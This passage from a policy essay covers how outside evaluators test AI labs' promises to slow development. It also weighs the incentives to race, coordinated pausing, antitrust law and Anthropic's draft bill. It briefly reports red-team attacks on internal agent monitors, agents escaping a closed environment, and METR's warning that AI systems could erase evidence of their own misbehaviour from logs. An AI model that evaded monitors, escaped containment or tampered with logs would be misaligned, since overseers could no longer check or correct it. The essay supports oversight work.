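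The percentage also doesn't show which version of Claude did the work, and a waiting period depends on the version. Brinsa reports that METR did learn the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees. That date is useful, but a small research team could have been using the model for weeks by then.

The strength of unreleased models is easier to measure, provided the company hands over the right ones. In September METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from information Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR also had ten working days to run a few tests itself. An outsider in this position can check some of the scores but may not know whether a stronger model exists.

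The hardest thing to check is whether safety work is real. Staff numbers and chip use measure effort rather than results, so a better method is to test the safeguards by attacking them. METR had one employee spend three weeks trying to get past part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and later repeated the exercise at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both attempts found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

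### How embedded evaluators work

Until recently, outside testers often received only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, adds that many dangers depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every use. The argument is even stronger for pacing, because testers cannot tell from a finished model which older model helped to build it.

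The first step is to choose the evaluators, and at present the company chooses them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks for expertise in testing frontier models and for independence, which rules out holding shares in the company. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. These may all be good choices, but a company that picks its own evaluators can pick lenient ones. It would be safer if someone else chose them from a list that several companies had accepted.

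Outside evaluators also need access to the developer. Six METR employees have company equipment and desks at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Working inside the company helps because evaluators who have to request each document see only what they know to ask for. They may also miss errors in a summary. For example, METR found in its review of Anthropic's February risk report that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one.

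The evaluators then need the right to report what they find. Under the October arrangement, METR can publish its conclusions freely, with limited exceptions for sensitive information, according to Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026). But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings carry little weight in development decisions.

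Amodei cites as a precedent the government examiners who work inside large American banks, reading internal records and questioning staff. They have legal authority to request information, and regulators can order a bank to change its practices. METR has no such powers, but it has more freedom to publish than bank examiners, who keep most of their findings confidential.

Federal Reserve supervisors have strong powers and had found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in March 2023, but they still did not get them fixed in time. An embedded evaluator with no power to order anything depends even more on someone else acting on the findings.

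### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models is the fullest trial of deep access so far. It began in August, two months before Anthropic announced the embedded team. METR interviewed staff, reviewed benchmark scores, and saw data on each stage of training and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or get a chance to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of what they could do.

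METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part midway through the study, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. This is the most important gap for pacing. The rest of the study cannot fill it, because a company can improve its models quickly with a small share of its chips or slowly with a large one.

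METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR raised commitments of around $71 million from other sources in the six months to August. One member of the team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this possible conflict of interest and had a colleague without it review the person's work.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in training methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

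Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, its responsible scaling officer, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. The reason is respectable and even supports pacing, since publishing a faster way to train models would speed up every rival. But the same reason could justify withholding nearly anything of interest about the speed of AI research.

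By contrast, developers had restricted earlier assessments very little. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to their most capable internal models and withheld almost nothing that mattered to the conclusions. On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but removed nothing from it.

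In November, the company had only a right to redact, but it still removed a great deal. The November team had seen commercial secrets, while the October reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Evaluators who get deeper access should therefore expect to show less of what they saw, even on better terms.

### What a verdict is worth without its evidence

METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Readers can fairly conclude that METR believes the pace roughly doubled and that Anthropic did not suppress this finding. The finding was somewhat awkward for Anthropic, which had publicly given a lower figure in August, so the company does not seem to have used its redactions to hide bad news. Investors, however, may not have seen the finding as bad news.

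It is harder to tell whether METR is right. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, and the METR team was not unanimous. Another honest and competent team might have read the same data differently.

The value of a verdict published without its evidence depends on how often the evaluator would clear a company that was cheating. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has kept its promise to slow down, and that the evaluator clears 95% of companies that keep such promises. If the evaluator would also clear 5% of cheats, a clean verdict raises the reader's confidence to 95%. If it would clear 30% of cheats, because it sees too few records or hopes to be invited back, confidence rises only to 76%. Without the evidence, readers have little basis for judging which kind of evaluator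 they are dealing with.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) similarly argues for publishing as much evidence as possible. If evaluators have to explain their evidence and methods, outsiders can tell which are competent, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Publication also lets rival developers copy safety practices they could not easily discuss in private, and brings in scientists who have much less to gain from speed than company employees do.

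Cotra thinks the current enthusiasm for verification is premature, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. Apollo is more optimistic, and wants developers to make definite safety claims for evaluators to verify or falsify.

Cotra is probably right about safety in general, but a promise about pace can be much more exact. An evaluator can mostly rely on dates to check whether anyone used a model for research before its fourteenth day. It is harder to tell whether AI has doubled the speed of research. METR took eleven weeks to study that question, and the answer is still uncertain. A verdict given without evidence is easier to trust when it concerns dates, because it depends less on the evaluator's judgement. Governments that want to be able to check pacing therefore have a reason to prefer simple rules, even where a more flexible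 rule would fit the risk better.

Some of the withheld evidence could also go to more people without becoming public. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A less drastic option would be to let a second evaluator read the same files and say whether it agrees.

### Whether other companies have followed

Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz praises the choice of partners but says the terms fall short of employee-level access. OpenAI gives each group what its assessment needs, so an evaluator that finds something unexpected may not be able to follow it up.

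Apollo is placing a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal. This rule protects OpenAI from office rumour, but it also gives the company some control over testimony that might embarrass it.

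In its first assessment at OpenAI, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but it won't see how OpenAI uses its other chips. That matters for pacing because when OpenAI restricted Astra in August, it moved most of the computing power it took from Astra to other models. The initial assessments cover alignment and safeguards, so the public may learn a good deal from them about OpenAI's safety without learning whether the company has slowed down.

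Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot early in the year, but neither seems to have announced employee-like access since. Anthropic and OpenAI have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. That pledge is looser than Altman's, and Mowshowitz finds it telling that OpenAI cited the Accord in November rather than Altman's promise.

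### Audits, private tests, whistleblowers and signed records

Evaluators placed inside a company also need tools for checking what it does. Under compute floors, the AI Futures Project would have auditors check that the computing power a company reports as serving customers is really used for that. If a company may use 5% of its compute for capability research but uses 7% and labels the extra 2% as customer work, its researchers get 40% more compute than the limit allows.

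An auditor could pick 150 hours of chip use at random from all the developer's records and trace each one to its real purpose. If 2% of the hours carry a false label, the auditor has about a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. If only 0.2% do, the chance drops to 26%. This works only if the auditor can recognise disguised research and the records cover every chip. To check that the records are complete, the auditor should also compare them with chip purchases, rental contracts and electricity use.

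The project suggests that the capability index, which would guide changes to the floors, include some private tests and evaluations that outsiders run on internal models. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access. Repeatable tests are especially useful when the company has redacted its other evidence.

Whistleblowers can reveal what the records leave out, such as a second cluster of chips or an order to relabel a project. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews and whistleblower protections might even be enough to verify how a company uses its compute, if the government imposed harsh penalties for cheating. A large training run would be hard to hide from the engineers who keep it going. But employees who own shares lose money if the company gets into trouble, and as AI agents take over routine research, fewer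 people may know what is happening.

Software attestations are records that a computer system signs automatically, showing for example which program ran, with which model and when. The signature makes later changes detectable. The hash that annawang proposed for starting a waiting period is similar, because it establishes which version of a model the company submitted. A company that controls its own machines might still run jobs outside the recording system. Proving that it hasn't probably requires features in the chips themselves, which matter most for agreements between countries.

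The company's models are another threat to these records. In October METR warned that AI systems could start covering up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and argued that developers should treat the tools that log model activity as critical to security. An auditor who relies on such logs needs to know which models could have edited them.

### Access that depends on goodwill

METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Even without explicit pressure, an evaluator that wants to see next year's models has a reason to soften what it writes about this year's, and readers would struggle to notice that it had.

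Companies also take a risk, because each outsider with employee-like access is another route by which secrets could leak. A leak to a foreign rival would shorten the lead that makes a slowdown possible. In two security incidents at METR this year, attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but a company would be right to ask about the incidents before handing over its training data.

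Even so, imperfect access has been useful. Without METR, the public would not have known how close Anthropic's private estimate in August was to a doubling. The main danger is that a company will present the evaluators' presence as approval, even of matters it kept them from checking.

A legal duty to admit evaluators would make them less dependent on companies' goodwill. In the meantime, companies could sign fixed-term contracts that they cannot end early because of a critical report, and let evaluators publish a list of refused requests. Neither measure would reveal how to train a better model.

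## Getting competing companies to slow down together

If outside evaluators confirmed that OpenAI had slowed down, Anthropic could slow down too or use the opportunity to get further ahead. Axios reported that Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Commercial incentives mostly discourage the companies from doing so, and US antitrust law limits what they can promise one another.

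### The incentive to race

Suppose two equally strong companies each decide whether to pace or race for a year. If nothing goes wrong, each earns $10 billion when both pace and $12 billion when both race, since better models bring in more business. If only one races, it earns $16 billion and the other earns $4 billion. If at least one company races, there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe that wipes out both companies' profits for the year. The table gives expected profits, with company A's first.

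| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | $10bn, $10bn | $2.8bn, $11.2bn |
| A races | $11.2bn, $2.8bn | $8.4bn, $8.4bn |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company earns more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and earn $8.4 billion each, instead of the $10 billion each would earn if they both slowed down.

The incentives depend on the size of the shared risk. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 17%, both companies earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so neither has a commercial reason to want an agreement. Above 37.5%, racing alone is worth less than $10 billion, and the companies are in the assurance game that Anthropic's June offer resembles. But in this example, pacing is never the more profitable choice if the rival races anyway, because the slower company faces the same risk of catastrophe and earns less in the meantime.

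Companies make this choice repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. Suppose that, at a 30% risk, each company paces for as long as the other does and races for good after the first breach. A company that cheats then gains $1.2 billion in the first year and loses $1.6 billion in every later year. Cheating isn't profitable if the company values next year's profits at 43% or more of this year's. If the rival takes two years to notice, the company collects the extra profit twice, and the threshold rises to 65%. But repetition deters cheating only while companies have future profits to lose, so a company that expects next year's models to settle the race for good has little reason to fear retaliation.

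Later formal models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its game, developers may sacrifice safety to finish first, but each decides only once, so none can slow down in response to a rival or punish one that speeds up.

### A model in which companies can respond

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would keep to a safe pace without a government making them. In their model, each company chooses a speed between zero (a pause) and one (full speed) and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one.

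There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits can happen at any time, and the danger stays the same or grows as the company gets further above it. A pause doesn't remove the danger until the threshold catches up. Each company's profits rise at a rate α with its own progress and fall at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

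When the companies are level and at the threshold, they can pace by moving along it together at speed *g*. Racing lets them advance faster by 1 − *g*. If both race, their profits therefore grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is what they give up by pacing together. A company that slows down while its rival races gives up more, (1 − *g*)α. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with the hazard of disaster:

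- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies race, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium, meaning that at least one company would gain by abandoning it.
- If the hazard is between the two amounts, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

Racing can fail in the last case because the leader's speed determines how dangerous the frontier is. A leader gains by staying at the threshold for a while before racing again, even if its rival never slows down. The simple payoff table leaves out this possibility.

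To illustrate how much risk the companies would accept, using made-up numbers, suppose that a year of full-speed progress doubles a company's profits, a year of its rival's progress cuts them by 29%, and the danger is the same at every point above the threshold.

| Speed of safety progress | Companies race if the annual risk is below | Constant racing is unstable if the annual risk is above |
|---|---|---|
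| 20% of full speed | 24% | 43% |
| 50% of full speed | 16% | 29% |
| 80% of full speed | 7% | 13% |

These companies would run a large risk of destroying themselves, and they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies also cared about harm to others. Faster safety progress helps because they then give up less growth by pacing. But when the danger rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety progresses at almost full speed.

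In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if two companies start level at the threshold, pacing is worth 16% more to them than racing. If one starts slightly ahead, racing from the start is worth 0.345 to it, on a scale where its initial profit rate is 1. Slowing down until its rival catches up is worth 0.340 if the rival then keeps racing, but about 0.370, by the same equations, if both then pace. So the leader should slow down only if it expects its rival to stop at the threshold too. Public endorsements of pacing therefore have some value even when nobody can enforce them, provided that rivals believe them.

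### When cooperation fails

Cooperation fails if the risk is too low, or if the companies think it is. In the model, both companies know the risk exactly, but real executives disagree about it. A company that believed the annual risk was 5% would race in every row of the table.

It also fails if safety is too far behind. In the middle row, the annual risk is 22% and companies value profits a year away at 61% of profits today. By Fudenberg and Koh's equations, two evenly matched companies would then pause only if they were less than about 3.3 months of full-speed progress above the threshold, which means waiting at most six and a half months. If they were further above it, they would accept the danger and race. If real companies behave like this, a voluntary agreement is much easier to reach before safety falls far behind than afterwards.

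Pacing can also fail when progress is hidden. In one version of the model, each company sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys its models. A company that cheats can then build a lasting lead before the other responds. With the same inputs, pacing survives a lag of up to about 19 months at an annual risk of 22%, but only about six months at 18%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten this lag. This version assumes that an AI model creates no danger until its company deploys it, but one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was an unreleased prototype.

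The model's most important simplification is probably that safety advances at the same speed whatever the companies do. They cannot move chips into safety research or learn more from stronger AI models. The model also has only two companies, and restraint would be harder to maintain in a larger group, because one member that races can bring back the danger for everyone. It has no finish line either, whereas the companies in Gan's three-company model can win customers by finishing first. Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint between profit-seeking companies is possible, but their results are weak evidence that it would last through a race to superintelligence.

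### Coordinated pausing

Continuous pacing requires companies to agree on where the safety threshold is at every moment. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed something simpler in 2023, under which developers carry on until a model fails a test. The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and similar ones.
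3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. Researchers find out why the model failed, and developers put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

A pause covers training and release. Developers also restrict access to similar models already on the market and stop publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett would set the bar for failure very high because the response is so intrusive. They leave open exactly where to set it and how to decide whether two models are similar. A company that wanted to keep working would have a reason to argue that its model was different.

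The scheme has four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, or each sign a contract with the same auditor, who would tell all of them to pause if any model failed. In the last version, the law would require them to pause.

Much of the first two steps is in place as of 2026. Developers and outside groups test frontier models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some training, though in response to real incidents rather than failed tests. For the third step, companies have a channel for warning one another. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to share information. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that few details about the agreement are public.

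No developer has announced a pause because a rival's model failed a test. Amodei came close to the idea in September when he wrote that every frontier company should "act as if" the Hugging Face break-in "had happened to them". Investigations take place, as in the fourth step, but the companies have no common thresholds of the kind the fifth step describes, and OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves when to resume. METR now works inside both companies, so it could serve as the shared auditor, but neither company has publicly committed to pausing when the other's model fails.

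### Why an agreement may break the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the central US law against anticompetitive agreements, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. But they usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, without considering the justification.

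Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court might well treat a coordinated pause as a restriction of output, because it is an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products. The risk differs between Alaga and Schuett's four versions of a coordinated pause.

| Version | What commits a company to pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
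|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing except public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between developers | High; a court may find it illegal *per se* |
| Shared auditor | Each developer's own contract with the auditor | Lower, but one company's failed test still restricts its rivals' output |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

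Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. When an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called that argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI is different because its worst risks fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and treble damages. State attorneys general and private customers can sue even if federal officials decide not to.

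For a pause to work, companies need definite commitments, a duty to notify one another, inspections and penalties for cheating. All of these also make the pause legally dangerous, because they help to prove that an agreement exists.

In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before it does. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to consent to the help. Felstead thinks this need for consent could turn the promise into an unlawful agreement if OpenAI ever carried it out.

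### Cooperation that carries less risk

Companies can cooperate in many ways without limiting one another's output. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, lists joint testing, reports of incidents and near misses, exchanges of alignment methods, and common technical standards. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Felstead suspects that they may have left out unreleased models, which matter most for pacing, because they feared regulators. An agreement meant to promote safety can still break antitrust law. If two companies set a minimum price for their safest models to pay for safety research, a court could treat it as price fixing.

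The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research some antitrust protection. Courts judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of three times as much. However, the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would help companies share safety research but not agree to slow development. A 2015 law also exempts exchanges of information about cybersecurity threats from antitrust law.

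Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before they carry it out. They have less general guidance, because the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that in July the agencies were working on an update. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues that companies can legally do more safety work together than the debate over a waiver suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

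### The waiver and the September lawsuit

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies "or at least enable" their discussions by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed a federal framework but did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start work, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). These positions are compatible if Altman meant testing and standards, which are already fairly safe under antitrust law. A limit on the rate of progress, the other half of Amodei's second step, is much riskier, and even a waiver for conversations might not cover it.

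On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and they want treble damages and an injunction. They hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer and the other executives' replies were the acceptance. They treat his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. They also cite OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who confirmed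 in September that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier.

According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs object to a "shortcut" in which collective restraint replaces each company's own responsibility. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they do not object to a company slowing down by itself.

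There seems to be little evidence of an agreement to slow down. The executives endorsed slowing down without saying by how much or when, and courts have held that companies do not break Section 1 merely by adjusting to one another's behaviour. Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work on safety is more useful to the plaintiffs, but companies can work together on safety without promising to slow down. The known slowdowns were also decisions by single companies. Fortune reported, for instance, that OpenAI paused training for a second time in September after its agents had again escaped a closed environment. METR estimates that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before, which won't help the plaintiffs show that subscribers got less.

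Even so, the lawsuit could hinder pacing somewhat if the plaintiffs lose. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company slows down only if it expects its rival to do the same, and companies can most easily create that expectation by saying publicly that they are willing to slow down. After September, a cautious lawyer would probably advise executives to say less publicly.

### Guidance or an exemption

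The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether companies need special protection if they agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. In the answers, published in November in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most respondents opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. Some wanted no special treatment at all, and at least one was willing to consider an exemption. The Chamber chose the experts, so their answers are better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how common each view is.

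Several respondents thought existing law was already adequate for distinguishing legitimate safety cooperation from collusion. Another, citing the engineers' case, doubted that the agencies are allowed to weigh safety against harm to competition at all. That respondent also preferred guidance to an exemption because guidance is easier to change as the technology develops. If the respondent's doubt is right, guidance could reduce the legal risk of joint testing and standards, but a binding agreement between companies to limit the pace of development would still need a change in the law or a government order.

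Officials in Washington have mostly not been keen on an antitrust exemption. Some senators tried to add one to the defence bill, as *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September. But the Trump administration has called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The article describes the request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC and would have a say in any new guidance, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation and for antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The two requests are compatible, because a company might want regulation and also want permission to coordinate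 until that regulation arrives.

### Does a joint slowdown protect the leaders?

Critics suspect that the leading companies want protection from competitors more than from AI. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to letting drug companies design an approval process so expensive that no generic drugs reach the market. It objects particularly to restrictions on open models, which give customers an alternative to paying Anthropic.

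Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", Fortune (2026) reported. He thought it too simple to say that regulation always entrenches big companies or always restrains them, because its effect depends so much on what the rules require.

How much a limit protects the leading companies depends on its design. A limit that applies only at the frontier lets smaller companies catch up, and in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium the leader often waits while its rival catches up. But the same limit also prevents newcomers from overtaking the established companies, which keep their customers and chips. Requiring expensive audits of every developer, or banning open models, would protect the leaders much more directly.

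The companies' own interests are also a poor guide to how safe an agreement would be. Fudenberg and Koh find that, under some conditions, two companies can earn more by taking turns developing above the safety threshold than by pacing. That would benefit their shareholders but expose everyone else to the danger. One of the Chamber's experts warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Both points support Karpf's objection to letting the industry police itself, and both are good reasons for someone other than the companies to set the threshold and decide who must obey it.

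*Correction: in the passage on OpenAI's summer pause, the September delay that Lotz reports was probably the company's second pause, not the July slowdown.*

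## Putting pacing into law

Companies can decline to join a voluntary slowdown or leave it whenever they like, but a statute binds every developer in the country. It also removes the antitrust risk of an agreement between competitors.

A statute changes incentives only if breaking it costs more than it earns. In the earlier example of two equal companies, one gained $1.2 billion a year by racing while the other paced. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the fine must exceed $2.4 billion to make cheating unprofitable. If each company expects the other to cheat, the fine must exceed $11.2 billion. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. A fine that size may persuade a company to file a report, but not to give up a lead. The power to stop a model's training or use is a better deterrent, because it takes away what the company hoped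 to gain.

The frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). They leave the speed of development to the companies. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that when people call for pacing, "no one knows what that means", and expects policymakers to adopt a flawed mechanism unless someone develops a better one first.

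### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's essay of 30 November offers an outline for such a law, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five principles:

1. A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one in-house. It discloses serious incidents and gives sensitive details to independent evaluators or regulators.
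2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block training and internal use as well as release if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, for example through a waiting period.
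5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The Straits Times reports a recommended waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The rule is simple once the waiting period has started, but it covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", and someone has to decide which models those are. If the developer decides, it can describe a major advance as a minor update.

According to Parekh, Amodei suggested two ways in September to implement the fifth principle. One was to limit the compute that companies use for capability research. The other, which he now prefers, is to block models that reach a capability threshold without safety and security to match. He argues that this rewards companies for making models safer rather than just for slowing down. Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together amount to something close to a licence to train, because an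 agency could stop a training run without showing imminent danger. Such a licence has the same weakness as a risk ceiling, since it depends on how well the agency judges the safeguards.

### The dispute over the leaked draft

Six weeks earlier, Politico had published a draft federal bill that Anthropic was showing to lawmakers. The bill was much weaker than the November principles. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), it would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

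Under the draft, the Commerce Department could not have issued the order itself. It would have had to petition a federal court, which would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The court would also have had to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft made Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model unblocked.

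A test of imminent danger can work as an emergency brake, but it does little for pacing. The swarm of misaligned agents that Amodei described in September could do far more than $1 billion of damage, but a judge might not call it imminent if it were six months away. The procedure could also be too slow, since a company that finishes a new model every two months might have the next one ready before the court ruled on the first.

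The draft relied on independent evaluators, who would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. They could certify themselves, and the companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Hashim did like the draft's provisions on company security, and thought the draft handled escaped models and automated AI research better than a rival House bill.

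Four days after the leak, Anthropic was promising revisions, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthony Cimino, who runs its federal affairs team, said the draft put the company's existing policy framework into legislative language. He said pacing was so new that staff were still working out whether and how to write it into legislation too. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that a company that circulates a bill is showing lawmakers what it is asking for. A weak draft can therefore do harm even if its author would welcome a stronger law.

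In early December, Amodei took responsibility in a long post, which 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) reproduces in translation. He said the text looked too much like a finished bill and overrode too much state law. He had not read it, because Anthropic was not yet making a serious attempt to pass it. But he defended making the government follow a set process, perhaps through the courts. In his view, an agency that can block models at will does not have to develop a rigorous procedure, and may end up more lenient than one that has to justify its decisions.

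He has a point, and Anthropic has reason to fear arbitrary decisions after the government took two of its models off the market for several weeks. But an agency can give reasons without meeting a standard as demanding as the draft's. Much depends on the burden of proof, since the draft required the government to prove that a model was dangerous, while a licensing system would require the company to show that it was safe enough. A law could let an agency decide by published standards and put its orders into effect immediately, while giving the company a fast appeal to a court. That would protect companies from arbitrary orders without letting them carry on during a long trial.

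### State laws and liability

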